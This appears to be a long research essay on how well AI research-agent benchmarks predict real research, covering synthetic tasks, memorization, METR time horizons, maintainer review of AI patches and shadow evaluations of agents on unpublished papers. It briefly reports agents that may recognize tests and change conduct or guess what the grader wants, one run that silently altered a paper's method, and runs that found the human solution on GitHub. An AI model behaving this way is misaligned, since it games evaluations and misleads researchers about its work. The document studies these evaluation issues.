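A third model wrote the scoring script. It uses macro-F1, which scores how well a classifier avoids misses and false alarms for each class, then averages those scores so that a rare type of damage counts as much as "intact". A score of 0.55 earns a silver medal and 0.68 a gold.

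Zhou and colleagues used these tasks to train agents, so they converted each result into a reward. An agent gets up to 0.1 for formatting its steps correctly and 0.3 for a valid submission. It gets another 0.1 for beating the median threshold, 0.2 each for reaching bronze and silver, and 0.1 for gold. An agent with perfect formatting whose classifier scores 0.60 reaches silver but not gold, so it gets 0.9.

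The task used no photographs of real roads, so an agent could win gold with a model that measures edges and would be useless on real asphalt. The automatic checks, which rejected 288 of 1,200 candidate tasks, tested whether the code ran and whether the thresholds were in a sensible order, but not whether a road engineer would recognize the problem.

### Lost memory or extra difficulty

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models from early 2023 on eleven tasks, each in a normal and an altered version. The models usually beat chance on the altered versions but did substantially worse than on the normal ones. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

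Such a drop has at least two possible causes. The model may have memorized answers or procedures that only work in the familiar version, or the altered version may be harder for anyone:

Drop = lost memory + extra difficulty

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always keep the difficulty equal. For example, base 11 needs one more digit than base 10. To name a note of a melody in an unusual key, a musician may first recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step.

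The models were also tested on whether they understood the altered rules. In base 9, for example, they had to name the number that follows a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so it is unlikely that it had just ignored the instructions, but a model can understand a rule and still make mistakes when applying it.

Comparing number bases gives better evidence of memorization. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Adding in base 9 is hardly more difficult than adding in base 8, so familiarity is the more likely explanation.

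In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty more tightly by changing the names and numbers but not the reasoning. They wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia excerpts, then replaced the people, places, dates and quantities with fictitious ones. Totals still had to add up, and events had to stay in order. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of the original questions correctly and 92.30% of the fictitious ones, so it made 1.78 times as many errors on the fictitious questions.

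When the nine models got a fictitious reasoning question wrong, they rarely gave the answer from the original Wikipedia version (1.0% to 3.2% of cases). Memory could still explain the drop in scores, because a model that knows the facts can use them, as well as the text, to answer the original question. The results fit this explanation fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, but only 1.7 points, which could be chance, on those whose answers stayed the same. If unfamiliar names had made the text harder to follow, scores should have dropped on both kinds of question. However, the two sets contain different questions, and three of the nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions of both.

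Models may recite from memory more often when a problem contradicts what they know. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the questions introduced rules contrary to fact. The paper attributes the drop to recitation, partly based on the model's written reasoning. Tighidet and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower when they replaced about half the details than when they replaced all of them. Altered physics also mixes the familiar with the invented, since gravity keeps its name and variables but follows a different formula. It may therefore be harder for a model than entirely invented physics.

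All of NewtonBench's tasks use altered laws, so its scores can't show how much the alteration itself costs. They do show how much other sources of difficulty matter. An agent has to find each law by running simulated experiments, either on the law alone or inside a system with other, known equations. OpenAI's GPT-5 found the correct form of the law in these percentages of runs:

| Setting | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
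|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 92.4 | 91.7 | 83.3 |
| Simple system | 94.4 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| Complex system | 68.8 | 47.2 | 29.9 |

The harder laws are more complicated and further from the originals, so a drop from left to right could have either cause. The laws stay the same from top to bottom, so GPT-5's drop from 83.3% to 29.9% on hard laws comes from the difficulty of the experiment. Someone who saw only the 29.9% might wrongly conclude that the model can't handle unfamiliar physics.

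Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested newer models' memory directly, using 118 problems from six scientific disciplines. They first gave fourteen models only the names of the variables and asked for the published formula, with five attempts per problem for each model. They counted a formula as remembered if at least three attempts matched it. All fourteen models remembered 11 of the formulas, and no model remembered 46 others.

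For each problem, Huang and colleagues then added a new element to a published formula and built a simulator that followed the resulting law. Agents could request measurements from the simulator and had to work out the full law. Remembering the published formula helped agents recover at least that part of the law, which they did in 92% of cases when every model remembered the formula and 61% when no model did. It made almost no difference to whether they recovered the complete law, including the new element, which they did in 12% to 13% of cases either way.

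OpenAI's GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of the problems whose published formula no model had memorized. This is strong evidence against the claim that current models can only retrieve known results.

A measure of recall can also help separate the two causes of a drop in score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that altering a problem lowers a model's score by 30 points on formulas it remembers and by 10 points on formulas it doesn't. The model couldn't have relied on memory for the second group, so the 10 points must come from extra difficulty. If the alteration adds the same difficulty to both groups, the other 20 points in the first group come from the model no longer being able to use its memory. That assumption needs checking, because famous formulas are often simpler than obscure ones.

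Benchmark builders can also keep the problem the same and change what the agent is told about it. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) varies how much prior knowledge an agent gets in simulated physics experiments. Because the underlying law can stay the same, researchers can separate the effect of its unfamiliarity from the effect of its complexity.

Agents may also recognize an invented problem as a test, since an imaginary company or a strange law of gravity is a fairly clear sign that somebody made the task up. Recognizing a test could change an agent's conduct, such as how carefully it follows the rules, without changing how well it writes code or analyzes data. It could also affect technical work if the agent guesses what the grader wants, or looks for a neat formula because test problems usually have one. Test recognition probably doesn't explain much of the drop that Tighidet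 and colleagues found, since their original questions look like an exam too. Builders could measure the effect by giving agents the same technical problem with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the scores.

### From small experiments to large ones

Even if an agent invents a good method for a toy problem, the method may not work elsewhere. Human researchers have this difficulty too, and there is good evidence on how often their methods transfer.

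Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested published changes to the Transformer, the design behind most language models. They tried each change in the same 223-million-parameter model with fixed training settings. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that their techniques had been implemented correctly.

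Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. They trained a standard Transformer and 19 modified ones, each with 1.2 billion parameters, and compared them on twelve language tests. Only two modifications (about 11%) were better than the standard model after a correction for the number of comparisons. One of these, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

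For all nine modified models that finished training at the larger size, the effect had the same direction as before, but their order changed. Among the seven that had looked promising at 1.2 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With seven models, this is indistinguishable from zero. The differences between the models were also small, so chance could have changed their order.

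These rates may be too pessimistic, because Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each modification. But the modifications came from published research on real language data, and a method that an agent develops on 147 artificial road images has probably been tested much less. This is a good reason for benchmarks to require that a method work in several settings, as Lyu and colleagues do, though HybridNorm would have passed a check at 1.2 billion parameters.

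The metric used in a small experiment can also be misleading. Researchers often judge a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, because calculating it takes little compute. One modification in the study, Sigmoid Attention, had a loss only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but its average accuracy on the language tests was 16 percentage points lower. An agent that looked only at the loss might have considered it nearly as good as the original.

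Some discoveries by agents hold up beyond the conditions in which the agents made them. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* describes SLDAgent, an agent that searches for scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's performance changes with quantities such as its size or the amount of training data. On every task, the agent's formulas made more accurate predictions outside the range of the original data than human researchers' formulas did. Scaling laws suit this kind of test well because their purpose is to predict the results of large experiments from small ones.

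### Whether toy scores predict real ones

A benchmark can be useful even if none of the methods agents invent for it transfer, as long as agents that do well on it also do well at real research. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on this because each of their problems has a second version in which the agent gets real scientific data and has to find a formula that fits unseen data better than the published one.

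Across the fourteen models, the correlation between average scores on real data and on invented laws was 0.83. It is still about 0.83 without GPT-4o-mini, which came last on both. A research team could therefore learn a lot from the invented version about which models are generally better at finding laws. The ranking isn't completely reliable, though. Kimi K3 came fourth on real data and tenth on invented laws, although many models in that part of the table have similar scores.

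A model's score on the invented version of a problem barely predicted its score on the real version. For GPT-6, the correlation between the two was 0.06. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, beat the published formula on real measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide but found only the general trend in the invented version. On a problem about how materials bend light, GPT-5.5 recovered the complete invented law but did worse than the published formula on real data.

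Part of this mismatch comes from the scoring. Huang and colleagues score formulas in the real version by how well they predict new data, and in the invented version by whether they have the right structure. The results would probably agree more often if both versions measured the same thing. Still, people forecasting automated research need to know which kinds of problem an agent can solve, and they can't learn that from a strong correlation between model averages.

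The task in both versions is also much the same, to find a formula from data with the variables already named, so the correlation of 0.83 can't be extended to research as a whole.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether practice on synthetic tasks makes a model better at real ones. After training on 848 of their invented tasks, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 won medals in 6 of 22 real Kaggle competitions, up from 3. Two smaller versions went from 3 to 5 and from 4 to 5. The models evidently learned something from tiny artificial datasets that helped in real competitions, but each gained only one to three medals. With AIDE, a different program for organizing the agent's work, the largest model won 3 medals both before and after training.

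### What generated data leaves out and what it supplies

Real datasets contain errors that nobody planned. Two road inspectors may disagree about a crack, one of them may label a whole afternoon's photographs with the wrong street, and a dirty lens may affect only the pictures from one car. Researchers often spend a lot of time finding such problems. The road damage task also has unequal classes and misleading labels, but only of the kinds that the program was written to produce.

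Many invented tasks have cleaner data than laboratory measurements. When Zheng and colleagues added very slight random noise (a level of 0.0001) to the measurements in NewtonBench, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 13% to 15%. Researchers still use the benchmark without noise, including in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). Scores from noise-free tests probably overstate how well the same agents would handle laboratory data.

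Huang and colleagues made their simulators more realistic by adding noise from real data. They fitted each invented law to the original measurements, removed any local trends from the differences between the law and the data, and added random samples of what remained to the simulator's output. Removing the trends is sensible if the agent is supposed to find one particular law, since a leftover trend would point to something else. But in real research a leftover trend may be the most interesting part of the data, as it was when Uranus's departures from its predicted path led astronomers to Neptune.

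Invented tasks also usually tell the agent which variables to consider. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticizes other physics benchmarks for presenting known laws with shifted parameters and a known set of relevant variables, which leaves the conceptual part of discovery largely untested. For example, an agent told to relate force to two masses and a distance doesn't have to work out that mass matters.

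The main argument for generated data is that the builders know the right answer. With real data they often don't, and a wrong answer can then score well. In one of Huang and colleagues' nuclear physics problems, a model's best-fitting formula contained a peak that doesn't exist in nature. When they compared pairs of models on the same problem, the model whose formula fit better had the more scientifically valid formula 53.6% of the time (counting ties in validity as half), barely above the 50% expected by chance.

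Real data can't supply the right answer to some questions. One of Zou and colleagues' tasks is to estimate the effect of a treatment, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Zou and colleagues therefore chose IHDP, a partly synthetic dataset that combines real background information about people with generated outcomes, so that the true effect is known.

Generated data also makes it easier to tell why a method failed. If a model does badly on ColoredMNIST, the likely reason is that it relied on color, because the dataset's creators made color a misleading cue. A model that does badly on images from a new hospital could be failing because of differences in the scanner, the patients, the labels or several of these. Researchers studying one weakness therefore have good reason to prefer ColoredMNIST, even though a hospital would learn little from the score.

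Builders can also combine generated tasks with real data. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) automatically creates research tasks from real datasets, each with a problem, a baseline and room for improvement. Agents then have to deal with the labeling errors and odd distributions in those datasets. But the builders no longer know the best possible answer, and a model's training data may include information about a public dataset.

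## Adding back messy workspaces and human grading

A researcher's project folder gets messy over a few months. It may contain two scripts with nearly the same name, the log of a crashed run, and a plot made before the team changed its metric. Most benchmark builders delete such files or never had them. A few recent studies keep them, or replace the automatic grader with a person who knows what the work is for.

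### Requests from the middle of a project

For *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) recruited researchers and collected the records of their sessions with AI agents and the complete workspaces. To make a task, they pick one request from a session, such as fixing a failed run or adding a table to a paper. They then replay all the recorded file changes up to that moment without cleaning anything up. The 75 workspaces contain 41 files on average, including outdated drafts and leftovers from failed attempts. In 65% of the tasks, an agent that the researcher used earlier produced some of the files.

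The agent also gets a summary of about ten earlier requests that still apply, condensed from an average of 36 messages. The test is otherwise messy, but here the builders have done some of the agent's work. A researcher who returns to a project after a month away has to work out which old decisions still hold.

An AI model, GLM-5.3, grades the result against a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no items. The agent never sees the checklist, and its instructions omit some items because a competent researcher could infer them. A run succeeds only if it satisfies every item. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 66.2% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%, while the other five models scored between 25.8% and 39.6%. Most failures were near misses. Even the weakest model satisfied about 80% of the items, and 47 of GPT-6.1-Sol's 76 failed runs missed only one or two.

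An agent can satisfy most of the items in a task and still ruin the work. In one task, a researcher was reproducing CylindFormer, a method for matching photographs to a three-dimensional scene, but one part of the training loss stayed at zero and each iteration took about 28 seconds. In two separate runs, the agent got training going again, with nonzero losses and changing parameters. The first run satisfied all 20 items. The second satisfied only 16 because the agent had altered the method, using squared distances where the paper uses unsquared ones and merging two separate tests of overlap into one. Lin and colleagues did not measure whether this made the final model less accurate, but the researcher could no longer present the results as a reproduction of the paper.

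Lin and colleagues also scored the same finished work several times, counting more of the checklist each time. They did this for three models that started out level:

| Model | General requirements only | Also earlier decisions and workspace | Full checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

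The general requirements cover the request itself and ordinary professional standards. The second column adds every requirement that follows from earlier decisions or from the papers, code and settings in the workspace.

The agents worked in the same workspace throughout and only the grading changed, so this table can't show that a messy workspace cuts success by half. Under an all-or-nothing rule, extra items can only lower the score. For example, an agent with an independent 95% chance of satisfying each item would pass 66% of tasks with 8 items and 46% of tasks with 15, even if the added items were no harder than the others.

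Of Kimi-K3's 225 runs, 93 met all the general requirements but violated an earlier decision or something in the project's materials. A check of only the general requirements would miss these violations and hide differences between models. In the table, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 are half a point apart in the first column and almost 12 points apart in the last.

Averaged over the seven models, agents met all the relevant requirements in 71% of cases for coding, but only 59% for study design and 57% for execution, which includes running experiments, diagnosing failures and deciding when to stop. Coding has more checklist items per task than either of the other two, so checklist length doesn't explain the gap. If these rates hold for research in general, a test made up mostly of coding has a positive coverage error.

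The benchmark resembles Brunswik's idea of interrupting people at random moments, but Lin and colleagues did not choose the moments at random. They kept only requests of medium or high difficulty whose outcome they could check, and usually looked for them near the middle of a session. In a trial with ten sessions, an agent satisfied 92% of the items for requests near the middle, compared with 96% for those just before and 98% for those just after. The scores therefore probably understate how well agents handle an average request. But the sessions contain only work that researchers chose to give to an agent, and the researchers may have kept the hardest parts for themselves.

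The AI judge is another weakness. Lin and colleagues compared two other AI judges and found that the judges agreed on 93% of the verdicts, but the same judge was stricter in nine out of ten disagreements. A slightly stricter judge can lower the success rate considerably when a run has to satisfy 16 items. Independent human annotators have not yet checked the verdicts.

### Sixteen kinds of messiness

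To find out whether messiness makes a task harder, one can compare tasks that have more or less of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this as part of its work on time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. The usual calculation assumes that difficulty for the agent rises steadily with the logarithm of the human time:

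Chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵝ]

t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) used tasks ranging from single steps that take under a minute, such as picking the right file from a list, to machine learning problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. They knew most of these tasks were cleaner than real work, so they listed 16 "messiness factors" that might make real tasks harder for agents.

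Several factors concern the situation, such as whether the problem is new to whoever works on it, whether the environment can change during the work, whether a limited resource can run out, and whether a mistake can be impossible to undo. Others concern feedback, such as whether the task comes with a way to check the answer and whether the instructions explain the scoring. Kwa and colleagues gave each of the longer tasks a messiness score from 0 to 16 by counting the factors present. Even the messiest tasks scored well below 16, and they judged that writing a good research paper would score higher than any of them.

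Kwa and colleagues report that models performed much worse on the messier tasks. But as newer models came out, success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Critics of METR's forecasts tend to cite the lower performance on messy tasks, while defenders tend to cite the similar rate of improvement.

The two findings are compatible, because messiness could lower every model's horizon without changing how fast horizons grow. Suppose it cuts each horizon to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Making up the difference would take log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. If the same trend holds on messy tasks, agents would reach a given horizon on them about 23 months later than on clean ones.

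This evidence is limited because Kwa and colleagues compared different tasks, so the messier ones may have been harder for other reasons. They also gave each factor the same weight when adding them up, though having no way to check an answer might matter far more than a tight budget. The models they tested were released no later than early 2025, and the tasks were much less messy than most research.

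### Contractors and maintainers

Because their tasks did not accurately represent real-world problems, Kwa and colleagues also ran a small check on issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. The issues were real work that METR needed done, and the models could not have seen the solutions. By contrast, about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, which supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

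Kwa and colleagues compared the agents with the repository's maintainers, who knew the code well, and with outside contractors, who were skilled but new to it. The contractors took several times as long as the maintainers. The agents succeeded about as often as one would expect from the contractors' times, and much less often than one would expect from the maintainers'.

In an invented example, an agent has a horizon of one hour, β is 1, and an issue takes a contractor an hour and a maintainer ten minutes. The contractor's time predicts a 50% chance of success, and the maintainer's predicts 1 / (1 + 1/6), or 86%. If the contractor's time gives the better prediction, a one-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds half the time on work that takes the maintainer about ten minutes.

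The result is based on a small number of issues, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But it exposes a weakness in comparing agents with humans on clean tasks. Everybody is a newcomer to a newly written task, so the humans lose the advantage they have in their own projects. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* similarly objects that METR's human testers worked with as little context as the agents and in equally limited environments. In the earlier notation for comparisons with humans, this makes eₖ, the effect of the test's conditions on the human, strongly negative, while dₖ, the effect on the agent, may be close to zero.

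A researcher who has spent a year on a project is like the maintainer. They know, for example, that one dataset has duplicate entries and that a colleague has already tried the obvious fix. The human experts in most research benchmarks are more like the contractors, even if they are very good at machine learning.

### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests or fixed scoring rules still decided most of the results in these comparisons. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at what happens when people review the work instead. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, using each project's real code. The issues had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR then ran the original human programmer's tests, which the agent had not seen, and the agent's code passed them 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 points).

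METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and found that the project could not accept any of them without substantial extra work. Four had passed all the original tests, but all four lacked adequate tests for the new code. Three of the four had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the original tests had not caught.

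The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four that passed, about a third of the average time the maintainers had spent on an issue. An agent that leaves a third of the work is still some help, but a person also has to read its code to find what is missing.

Working in a real public project also allowed contamination that task builders usually prevent. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human programmer's solution on GitHub, where the project is hosted.

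Zero acceptances out of 15 is consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to about 18%. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and they knew who had written the code. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and METR put little effort into getting the model to perform at its best.

A larger repeat fixed some of these problems. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that five AI models had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted in the past. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

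The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of those human patches, so some rejections of AI code must come from differences of taste or from standards that have changed since. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. The models scored 35 points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests before this correction, and 24 points lower after it. Even with the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

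This result is much milder than none out of 15, partly because METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been a problem in all four passing submissions in the earlier study. The issues were also far smaller, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines instead of more than 500. And four of the five models were at least as new as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which suggests that developers can train models to meet such standards.

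METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the models that had been the best at their release, so it is unclear whether the gap was growing. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from the second half of 2025. They had one attempt per issue, whereas human programmers usually get comments from a reviewer and try again, so a rejected patch would often be accepted after one round of comments.

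### Separating the workspace from the grader

A real project differs from a clean test in both its workspace and its grader, and a comparison between the two mixes the effects. They can be separated by changing one at a time. Call the agent's score C on clean tasks with automatic grading, M on messy tasks with automatic grading, and H on messy tasks with human grading. Then:

C − H = (C − M) + (M − H)

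The first bracket is the effect of the workspace and the second is the effect of the grader.

METR's 2025 study gives a rough estimate of the effects of messy workspaces and human grading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon on METR's standard tasks was about an hour. With β set to 1, the formula predicts that it would succeed on 43% of clean tasks that take 1.3 hours. In the real projects it passed the tests on 38%, so the messy workspace seems to have lowered its success rate by only about 5 percentage points. METR also concludes that getting the code's core function right was no harder on these issues than on its standard tasks of about an hour. Human review then reduced the model's score from 38% to zero.

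Grading clearly seems to matter more than the workspace here, but that is hard to reconcile with the study of internal issues. The 1.3 hours are the maintainers' times, and agents on METR's internal issues did much worse than expected from maintainers' times. If newcomers would have needed several times as long on the open-source issues too, the agent did surprisingly well. The most likely reason is that both projects are public and well documented. All discussion about them is public, so an agent can read it, and the model had probably seen much of their code in training. Few research projects are like that, so an unfamiliar workspace could lower an agent's performance by more than these five points.

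The size of the grading effect also depends on the workspace. An invented task with an empty folder has no team naming rules to ignore and no decision from last month to undo, so even a strict human grader can't fault the agent for either. The drop in the ARE-bench table comes almost entirely from requirements that follow from the project's earlier decisions and existing materials. Adding human graders to a clean benchmark would therefore probably produce a smaller effect than METR found.

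ARE-bench could be used to measure C − M for real research, which none of these studies has done. Its builders have the complete workspaces, so they could give agents the same request with and without the outdated files, score both attempts with the same checklist, and take the difference. Lin and colleagues mention such experiments as future work.

### METR's update of November 2026

Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, and METR has changed its tests to keep up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task agents can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's task suites, compared with about seven months in the first study. At the new pace, a tenfold disadvantage on messy tasks would mean a delay of 12 months instead of 23, again assuming that progress on messy tasks is equally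 fast.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

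METR's update also includes tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded.

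The results of the second task are hard to interpret. According to Newsroom America, METR staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The article also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both could be true if a design can pass the bar without being useful, or if the first statement covers a different set of designs. Either way, the models have improved within a year at a task that no automatic test can score, but their designs seem to fall short of what METR's own researchers would want.

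These tasks differ from METR's standard ones in both content and grading, so the results may be weaker because the models are worse at judgment, or because human graders catch faults that an automatic score would have missed in any task. One reason to expect a real weakness is that developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. This kind of training is harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to become clear, as with the choice of a research direction. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

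### From software to research

Most of the evidence on human grading comes from software, and it applies only partly to research. In both fields, automatic checks cover a fraction of what people want, but the failures differ. In METR's 2025 study, the most common faults in code that passed its tests were missing tests and poor documentation, which a competent programmer can spot and fix in half an hour. On ARE-bench, 86% to 93% of each model's failed runs contained a correctness error, such as a literature review that described research on one form of cell death as if it concerned another. A reader would need to know the subject to notice this error, and might do so only after building on the review.

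Human graders probably also agree less in research than in software. Open-source maintainers apply their projects' written standards every week. If even they reject a third of the human patches their own projects once accepted, two researchers judging whether an experiment was worth running will often disagree too. A study that replaces a metric with human judgment therefore needs several graders per task, or human work for comparison, to tell a weak agent from a demanding grader.

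Feedback is also slower in research. A programmer can run a test in seconds, while the sparse attention researcher may wait days for a training run. Some research tasks have quick feedback, such as making a training script run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used that task and found that people got further in a given time with a newer model. The results from METR's standard tasks should carry over best to research with quick feedback.

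AI companies have begun to compare benchmark results with their own research work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, for tasks models complete 80% of the time, METR's data imply task lengths 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times those Google measured.

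The ratios are rough because Naam had to estimate the METR figures from the models' scores on another index, and OpenAI and Google chose and timed their tasks in their own ways. But they are much larger than the factor of 2.3 uncertainty that ErnestScribbler found in the horizons. If the ratio stayed at 33, agents would need about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's current rate, to complete tasks on the companies' measures as long as those they now complete on METR's. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because the length of task OpenAI's models could complete internally rose more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

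## Case studies on unpublished research and everyday research work

OpenAI and Google can compare benchmarks with real research because they have plenty of unpublished work. Two outside groups have recently made similar comparisons with far fewer tasks, but they published much more detail about what went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, and Epoch AI gave agents ordinary jobs from its own office.

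### How a shadow evaluation works

For their shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues worked with the authors of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. They went through these steps:

1. The authors write down one main question from their paper and some background, without saying which approach looks promising.
2. They estimate how much computing the question needs, which helps the organizers set the agent's budget.
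3. The agent researches the question and writes a conference paper about it.
4. The authors review the agent's paper as if it were a NeurIPS submission.
5. The organizers read the agent's logs to find out why it did well or badly.

Because the answer is unpublished, task designers don't have to block the web or invent a problem. They also don't have to choose a metric in advance, since the graders know the subject well enough to judge whatever the agent produces.

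This protection lasts only until the paper comes out. One of the two papers became public after the experiment, so an agent could now find the answer with an ordinary search. The other was still private when the study appeared in August 2026, so Kirgis and colleagues withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for that question. As a result, outsiders can't properly check that half of the evidence.

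The public paper is about personas, the stable patterns in how a language model behaves, such as formality or caution. The agent had to find out whether researchers can measure and control these traits by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

The private paper is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, such as hospital records, by reading labeled examples alongside the new cases. Its accuracy can drop without warning if the new cases differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect these drops without access to the right answers for the new cases, and without going off when the data changed harmlessly.

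The TabPFN question left the solution open, but it listed features of the model that a good alarm should use and called for a method that works because of those features. A researcher starting from nothing would have had to discover that this was a sensible direction. The agent also had some weak assurance that the question was feasible, since it came from a project that had already led to a paper.

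### Six days with Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use tools and delegate jobs to subagents, which are further copies of a model. The agent for each question had $3,000 of credit for running the model, additional credit for renting GPUs, and its own virtual computer. The original deadline was five days, but both agents submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject". Kirgis and colleagues then gave them another day, fixed a bug in OpenClaw, and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were very hard to understand.

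| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1 to 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Grader's confidence (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |
| References in agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in authors' paper | 52 | 69 |
| Share of model credit used | just over a third | about 40% |

An overall score of 2 means "Reject" and 1 means "Strong Reject". Both papers also ran over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

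The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from the OpenClaw bug. They ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. During the TabPFN run, four rented GPU servers kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it.

In both cases, the original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the Personas agent, which had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, settled on the first method after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. Both agents relied on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand.

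A failed experiment is weak evidence against a hypothesis if the experiment would probably have failed even if the hypothesis were true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true and that a test gives a false positive 5% of the time. A negative result should lower the 30% to about 4% if the test detects a true effect 90% of the time, but only to about 24% if it detects one 30% of the time. In the second case, the hypothesis is almost as promising as before, so the sensible next step is a better test.

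The agents could easily have afforded better tests. They could check their spending at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. But one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents are poor at judging how much they can do in a few hours, because they learned from human writing but work much faster than people.

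The agents had access to the literature, but Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents' final papers engaged with earlier work only shallowly. The Personas agent cited less than a third as many works as the authors, and the TabPFN agent about half as many. The agents had evidently read a fair amount, since their literature reviews impressed the authors. A literature ban would have hindered these agents less than it would hinder a researcher who uses the literature well.

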